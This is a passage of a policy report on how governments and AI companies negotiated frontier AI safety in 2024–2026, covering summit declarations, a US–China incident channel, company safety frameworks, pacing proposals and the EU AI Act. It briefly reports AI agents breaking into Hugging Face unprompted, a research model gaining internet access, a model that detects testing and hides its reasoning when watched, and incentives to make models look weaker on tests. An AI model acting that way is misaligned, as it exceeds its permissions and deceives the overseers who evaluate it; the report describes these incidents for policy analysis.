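The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one on children's safety online, they committed to age-appropriate AI systems and to joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. A month earlier, the group had updated the reporting framework that accompanies its 2023 code of conduct for developers, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts.

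Protecting children is a worthwhile aim on which these governments can agree without any of them losing ground to the others. Frontier AI is different because six of the seven countries depend on the United States for the most capable models. "Trusted access", meaning which allies may use the strongest American models and on what terms, is therefore a divisive subject within the group. Tanner and colleagues report that after the United States temporarily restricted Anthropic's newest models, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access. An ally that needs Washington to grant it access is poorly placed to demand stricter testing of American companies, even in a small group.

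### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would matter more than any of the others. Their officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

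| Leaders' meeting in 2026 | What came out of it on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A plan for talks between the governments | Public statements |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Matching written texts |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Spoken remarks by American officials |

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and President Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and confirmed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). It would be the first under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators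 took charge of the subject because they already met often, and the talks would probably move towards export controls.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides kept chip exports out of the discussion. Excluding chip exports made it easier to agree on incidents, but it also removed the concession China would probably value most, so neither side could trade access to chips for restraint in developing AI.

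Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session during those September meetings, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The leaders met in Washington later that week. Both governments then announced, in almost the same words, that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, would hold the next exchange in November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side.

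The leaders sounded less alike. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", the term he prefers, "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks).

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", which was surprising because he had insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. Officials had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網.

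### Why the incident channel was slow to start

The channel was not yet operating nearly two months after the two governments agreed on it. VOA, citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that communication about AI incidents still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a day later that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

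Both countries want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. This had recently happened in the United States, where agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects governments to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

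Triolo writes that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government can count on getting that information now. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no deadlines for reporting. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies. Many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records.

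Choosing a threshold is also difficult because a warning reveals secrets. Suppose a government's silence about an accident could lead the other side to mistake it for an attack, which would do 100 units of harm. A warning that reveals secrets worth 4 units is then worthwhile only if the risk of that mistake is above 4%. If the secrets are worth 15 units, the risk has to be above 15%, so the government would stay silent about many more accidents. Triolo similarly says that the channel's durability depends on how it protects sensitive information.

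China and the United States keep some channels open despite their rivalry. Their militaries have met under a maritime safety agreement since the 1990s. In 2026 they held working group meetings in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November to review how well both sides were following rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington at the start of November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A navy knows what its own ships did and can order them to behave differently. For an AI channel, each government needs the same knowledge of its private companies, so part of the delay comes from weak domestic rules rather than mistrust between the two governments.

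It is also too early to call the channel a failure, since two months is a short time to build anything new. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University, which involves experts and former officials, has lasted seven years on what another participant, David Edelman, calls mutual interest rather than trust. Its members can explore ideas, but they cannot commit governments to act on them.

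### Human control of military decisions

Bessent gave the only detailed account of the military understanding, in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from that interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved. The second is much weaker because it would allow a general to approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets, which the first would prohibit.

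Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Volný's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, observes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The ministry's account is consistent with what Bessent said but does not confirm it.

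Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding covered fewer decisions than the later one, but it was easier to define, and both governments included it in their written summaries of the meeting.

It would be difficult to verify in any case, since an outsider examining a drone after a strike could not easily tell whether a person had approved the target. Armies also face pressure to cheat, because one that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. A cautious AI company faces the same problem when its rival hurries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, says that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear.

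### Size, subject and rivalry

The smaller of these forums did not produce deeper commitments. The G7, with only seven countries, left its own reporting framework out of the leaders' texts. The United States and China had no third party to obstruct them, and after three leaders' meetings they had a dialogue, an idle channel and an unwritten understanding.

The two-party talks did, however, come closer to addressing frontier risk than anything at Évian or in San Francisco. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent said they could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A small forum may therefore make it easier to discuss frontier risk, even if its members then fail to make binding commitments.

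The forums differ in subject as well as size, which limits what comparing them can show. The UN talks included development because poorer countries were present. Pax Silica covers supply chains because the United States invited countries that matter to them. Two forums of different sizes negotiating the same text would make a more informative comparison. The closest case is incident reporting, which the G7 leaders discussed and for which the American and Chinese governments planned a channel. Neither forum had a working mechanism by mid-November, so the smaller one produced a more specific promise but no clear difference in practice.

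Pax Silica is another partial comparison, because the United States organised both the 35-party statement in June and the ten-party declaration in November. The November declaration covers a narrower subject and defines it in more detail. It still contains no specific duties, even though its signatories are friendly governments with similar aims.

The forums' results also depend on one another. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. If they were right, some of the largest forum's weakness comes from the rivalry between two of its members, though someone who looked only at the UN could easily attribute it to the other 191.

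None of these forums seriously negotiated a limit on AI development. Keeping a group small has therefore not been enough to start such negotiations, but this doesn't show that a small group would fail to agree on a limit if it tried.

### Could middle powers set the terms?

Other countries could try to act without waiting for the two leaders. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU make access to their combined markets depend on safety. Under their plan, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), AI companies would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and agree on a common position before the Geneva summit in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have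 endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

Unlike the summit declarations, the plan gives companies something to lose. It also works without a treaty that the American Senate would have to approve. But it needs enough countries to take part. If testing and delay would reduce a developer's profits by 20 and each country's market is worth 4, the developer would rather abandon four countries, and lose 16, than comply. It would lose 24 by abandoning six, so it would comply if all six kept to the plan.

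LaForge and Orr accept that agreement will be hard to secure. Each country would be tempted to exempt itself so that its hospitals and businesses could have the newest model immediately while other countries insisted on the tests. If one of the six countries in this example left, the developer would have no reason to test for the other five, because their markets are worth exactly as much as it would lose by testing. A seventh member would give the group some protection if one country left.

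The United States could also retaliate. Trump said in November that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and India, Japan and South Korea had signed the San Francisco Declaration that same week. These countries rely on American chips and models, and would risk losing access to them by regulating the companies that supply them. China's open models pose a different problem, because a government can forbid a company to sell an untested model but would find it much harder to stop people from downloading one.

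## What AI companies have promised and done

Companies, not governments, decide when to train and release frontier models. They can make promises without waiting for a parliament to approve them, and most of the forums described so far have more members than the dozen or so companies that matter most. If the large number of parties were the main obstacle, companies should have found it easier than governments did to make firm promises.

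### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, while governments agreed on their own declarations, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. All 20 accepted the same text, in which each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
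- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not;
- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The promise not to develop a model goes further than anything governments signed at the four summits. But each company sets its own thresholds, so 20 companies could keep the promise while defining intolerable risk in 20 different ways. They could also withhold commercially sensitive details, and they faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

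METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published frameworks in late 2025.

| Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their safety frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the summit deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. Governments let their own deadline for risk thresholds lapse at the same summit.

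The 12 signatories that had published a framework include the five American developers with the most computing power, so compliance is better than the 60% figure suggests. The worst gap is in China, where none of the three signatories had published a framework and Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance had never joined.

Those three made promises at home instead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and attracted five new signatories. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it has not published the results,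 so rivals cannot tell how careful it is.

### How good the frameworks are

In a typical framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them. It also specifies which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each level of capability.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would score 52%, so companies could improve considerably using practices that already exist. Most had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named a capability level at which they would pause development. Without such a level, it is hard to see how anyone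 could tell whether a company had broken its Seoul promise not to develop a model. The scores measure only what companies have written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

Mengesha finds the frameworks strong on decisions inside one company, with clear triggers and named people in charge, but weak on anything that involves several companies. For example, they contain no joint plan for a failure that starts in one company's model and spreads through another's customers.

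Some of these promises have since become law. According to Zhang and colleagues, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it since January 2026, and New York passed a similar law in December 2025. California's law makes it harder for developers to break their promises quietly, but they can still weaken their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons.

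### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It reasoned that a rival's unsafe system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less.

The company's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, omits these conditions in paraphrasing the clause as permission to cut corners if someone else does.

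Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. It said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Mengesha has mixed feelings about the clause because it is conditional and transparent, as a good coordination mechanism should be, but can only relax the company's promises.

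In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 its policy had been to stop training more capable models if the right safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

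The earlier argument, that one more careless company adds little risk, depends on how the companies' risks combine. Suppose three companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and one becomes reckless and raises its chance to 20%. If the other two stay careful, the total risk is 28%. If they relax to 15% each, it is 42%. Their restraint would be pointless only if the most reckless company determined the whole risk, as in Polborn's model.

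### How a conditional promise helps or unravels

A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be better than an unconditional one. In the example with two developers, A and B each got 1 if both made a safety effort, and B got 2 by free riding on A. If A promises to contribute whatever happens, B can take 2 in every round. If A promises to contribute only until B stops, B gets 2 once by stopping and nothing afterwards, but 1 in every round by contributing. B then does better by contributing if the chance of another round is above 50%.

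This works only if B loses something when A stops. A rival that thinks catastrophe is unlikely would hardly mind if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, and one that expects to win the race within months may not care what happens later.

Company A also has to see what company B is doing. Suppose both have safeguards at level 10, and each promises to match the other. Each can see the other's accidents more easily than its precautions, so each thinks the other's level is 1 lower than it is. Both go down to 9, then to 8, and after ten rounds neither has any safeguards left, although neither meant to be less careful than the other.

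OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would prevent this if the companies made only small errors in judging each other. Suppose both are at level 10 and must stay at least 1 above the level they see. If each underestimates the other by 1, it sees 9 and remains at 10. But if each underestimates the other by 2, it sees 8 and moves to 9, and the slide begins again. The condition is therefore enough only if companies have fairly accurate information about one another.

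Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and governments would file standardized plans in advance for what they would do in particular scenarios. A company might have to post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The registry would work well for clauses that depend on what rivals do, because a company considering cutting its safeguards would know how its competitors planned to respond.

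The existing clauses set out when a company may do less because a rival has done less, but none commits it to do more if a rival does more.

### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began asking for promises of that second kind. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

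On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

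The essay also explains why Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying those models. Current models show such behaviour, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying it could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step in Amodei's plan | Who has to agree |
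|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work permanently inside each company | Each company can decide alone |
| Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress | The other frontier companies, with government help on competition law |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | The American and Chinese governments above all |

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and without conditions. They get desks, badges and company laptops, and they can examine both the finished products and how Anthropic trains its models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they may also publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, although Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily, unlike a bank.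 Such evaluators could provide the early warning that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Amodei attached a condition to his other proposals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He said a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest, followed by shared testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

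Rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "we will do the same" about the evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was also supportive. Only Altman matched a specific promise, and nobody offered to slow down by a stated amount if the others did. Such an offer would have been the simplest way to turn agreement in principle into a conditional commitment.

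The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. By November, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators.

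The same essay describes how one company's promise can spread without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies tend to take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account, though OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Looser promises can spread too. OpenAI adopted its rival-dependent clause six months after Anthropic did. Amodei also admits that a company has more of this influence if it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

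### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei asked the US government for waivers so that companies could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because competition law treats some kinds of cooperation differently from others.

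| What companies do | Usual position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Several companies ask Congress for a limit | Lawful, even if the limit would hurt their competitors |
| Companies develop common tests | Usually lawful, but courts weigh any harm to competition against the benefits |
| Companies agree to delay or limit their products | Risky, because courts tend to treat it like any other agreement to restrict output |
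| Companies obey a limit set by federal law | Lawful |

A good motive is little defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding in effect that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous for an industry. AI companies that agreed to limit how fast they develop AI would be making a very similar argument, though about a much larger danger.

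On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need to show more than similar statements, because companies that independently reach the same decision do not break the law. However, even a weak suit could discourage executives from replying to one another in public, which is how conditional promises begin.

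When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would be a weaker basis for a limit on speed, because customers could still sue even if regulators promised not to.

Companies face a legal obstacle to agreements regardless of how many of them there are. An agreement between two leading developers could carry more legal risk than one among twenty small developers, because the two have more market power.

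### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and AMD, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon own much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

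The accord fits on one page. Each company undertakes to create four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

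The accord's most concrete promise concerns the summer's incidents. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies promised to stop their models from hacking into computer systems or gaining access to them in ways nobody intended. This is a promise about results, so outsiders could notice if a company broke it.

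The rest is harder to check because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and decide what to show it, so two clean audits may mean quite different things. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that governments might later turn these measures into law.

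Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord contains no penalties and, as Gan stresses, no limit on speed. It also omits the Seoul promise to set thresholds and not develop a model that cannot be kept below them. All six companies had already made that promise and published frameworks, so the accord mostly added auditing and board attention.

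### How to measure a capability limit

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI came closer to proposing a real limit. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, where the model gave probability p to each word that actually came next,

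perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better predictions lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a floor. For example, developers might promise not to go below 6 without proof of adequate safeguards.

The measure is easy to calculate, improves smoothly as models grow, and doesn't require anyone to guess which skills will be dangerous.

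Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity was the wrong measure. Kaplan's reasons were that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model far better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

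A limit would also change the incentive to game tests. Developers normally want high scores, and evaluators have learned to watch for exaggeration. With a limit in place, a company would want its model to look weak, and it could make the model worse at predicting the test passages without losing anything its customers value.

The alternatives also have faults. Rodriguez compares a limit on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Limits could instead apply when a model shows a particular dangerous capability, but a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. OpenAI's outside testers found that its model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

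Kaplan's objections are technical, and Anthropic responded with data rather than refusing. Both companies say they want some kind of limit, but their disagreement is hard to settle because a measure that favours one company's training methods would also give that company a competitive advantage.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its own work unilaterally. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Rodriguez mentions that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for "a few weeks" and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

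These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the argument that rivals cannot restrain themselves, because OpenAI stopped valuable work while its competitors carried on. It also used the time to make changes, and says its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

But both pauses were short. In Gan's example, a month's delay by one company alone would lower its expected value by 2.75%, so an 11-day delay would lower it by about 1%. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because a model that gets out can damage the company's reputation and bring lawsuits, whatever it does to everyone else. In Olson's terms, OpenAI gained enough from the pause to justify bearing the loss alone, which may not be true of a year-long pause.

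According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI after the testing that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI was willing to stop for a fault it could repair in days, but it did not wait for the testers' doubt to be resolved, which might have taken much longer.

Longer pauses may also start to put companies further behind. If AI agents let a competitor do three months of research in one, a company that stops for a month will fall behind by what used to be three months of research. Rodriguez concludes from this that someone has to set rules for all the companies at once.

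### Whether fewer signatories made firmer promises

| Promise | Companies | Strongest term | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | No required outside check |
| White House Accord | 6 | Controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor the company chooses |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a matching promise from OpenAI | Permanent access, and at Anthropic the right to publish | The evaluators |
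| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026 | 1 | To stop training if safeguards were not ready | Mainly Anthropic itself |

Smaller groups of companies accepted better checks but not stricter limits. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised less about what they would refuse to build than the 20 in Seoul did. All six were American and only one government took part, which should have made a demanding text easier to agree on, but that government did not want the companies to slow down.

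The timing complicates the comparison. AI agents had broken into outside systems by September 2026, and companies may have accepted auditors because of those break-ins rather than because fewer companies were involved. The smaller groups also consisted of companies that had already done the most. Anthropic could let evaluators in without anyone else's agreement, so its promise is weak evidence of what a group of two could negotiate.

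Anthropic's former commitment to pause is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that coordination stalls because many actors are involved. Anthropic made it alone, so it did not have to negotiate or weaken the wording to win agreement, and the commitment was firmer than anything a group of companies has signed. Anthropic dropped it after less than two and a half years, largely because its competitors had not made the same promise.

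## How governments weigh safety against innovation and national advantage

Like Anthropic, governments often cite their competitors as a reason to avoid binding commitments. But they also treat AI as a source of wealth and military power, so some might refuse a joint limit even if every rival accepted it.

### New names and new mandates

Britain changed its priorities on AI safety in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on dangerous capabilities, so its mandate became narrower but not obviously weaker.

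On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Other countries' institutes need its cooperation to create a common testing standard, but it now has to resist some of their governments' rules.

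The United States and China published national AI plans three days apart in July 2025. The American AI Action Plan of 23 July, titled *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 measures, many of them meant to remove regulation, build data centres and export American technology. The same day, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which gives its aim as "continued technological dominance". China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July proposes more help for poorer countries and international cooperation, mainly through the UN, on testing and on sharing information about threats.

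The American and Chinese governments both wanted to test models for dangerous capabilities, but they disagreed about who should set the standards. The American plan directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including those where China hoped to negotiate. Neither government's plan proposes limiting frontier development.

### The fear of losing investment

A government that regulates alone may drive developers elsewhere. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that most states therefore worry more about regulating too much than too little. It adds that the states with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

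The EU went ahead with its law in 2024 but postponed part of it two years later.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold separately, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of the rules for frontier models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

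The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to its high-risk AI rules to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. But the announcement of governments' approval, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, described the delay as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

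Both motives were probably real. Companies cannot easily follow rules whose technical details do not exist yet. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards were ready. But the final law has fixed dates, so companies get the extra time even if the standards arrive early.

The delay could have lasting effects because the rules are not retroactive. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, warning that hiring software released before December 2027 may escape the rules indefinitely unless its maker substantially changes it. This gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the act demands too much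 of high-risk systems, and that the amendment delayed those demands without fixing the problem.

The EU AI Act's rules for frontier models took effect on schedule. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Enforcement may still be weak. Lawfare cites a report that found the responsible office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

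The EU delayed duties that affect many European businesses and kept those that fall mainly on a few American developers. That is consistent with a fear of losing investment. According to Chatham House, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the frontier rules during negotiations over the AI Act, when the rules threatened to burden European developers too. The outcome also shows that this fear does not always prevent regulation. Frontier developers want European customers, and the European Commission reports that most of the developers covered by the rules have signed the EU's code of practice.

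The United States has much more frontier development to lose. In May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an order on testing new models because Trump worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and participation is voluntary. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

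CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the shorter review period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. Sacks also expected the tests to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability. The government thus accepted safety testing on the condition that it would hardly slow companies down. A rule shared with other governments could have allowed a longer review without putting American companies at a disadvantage, but the White House did not propose one.

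### Secrecy and verification

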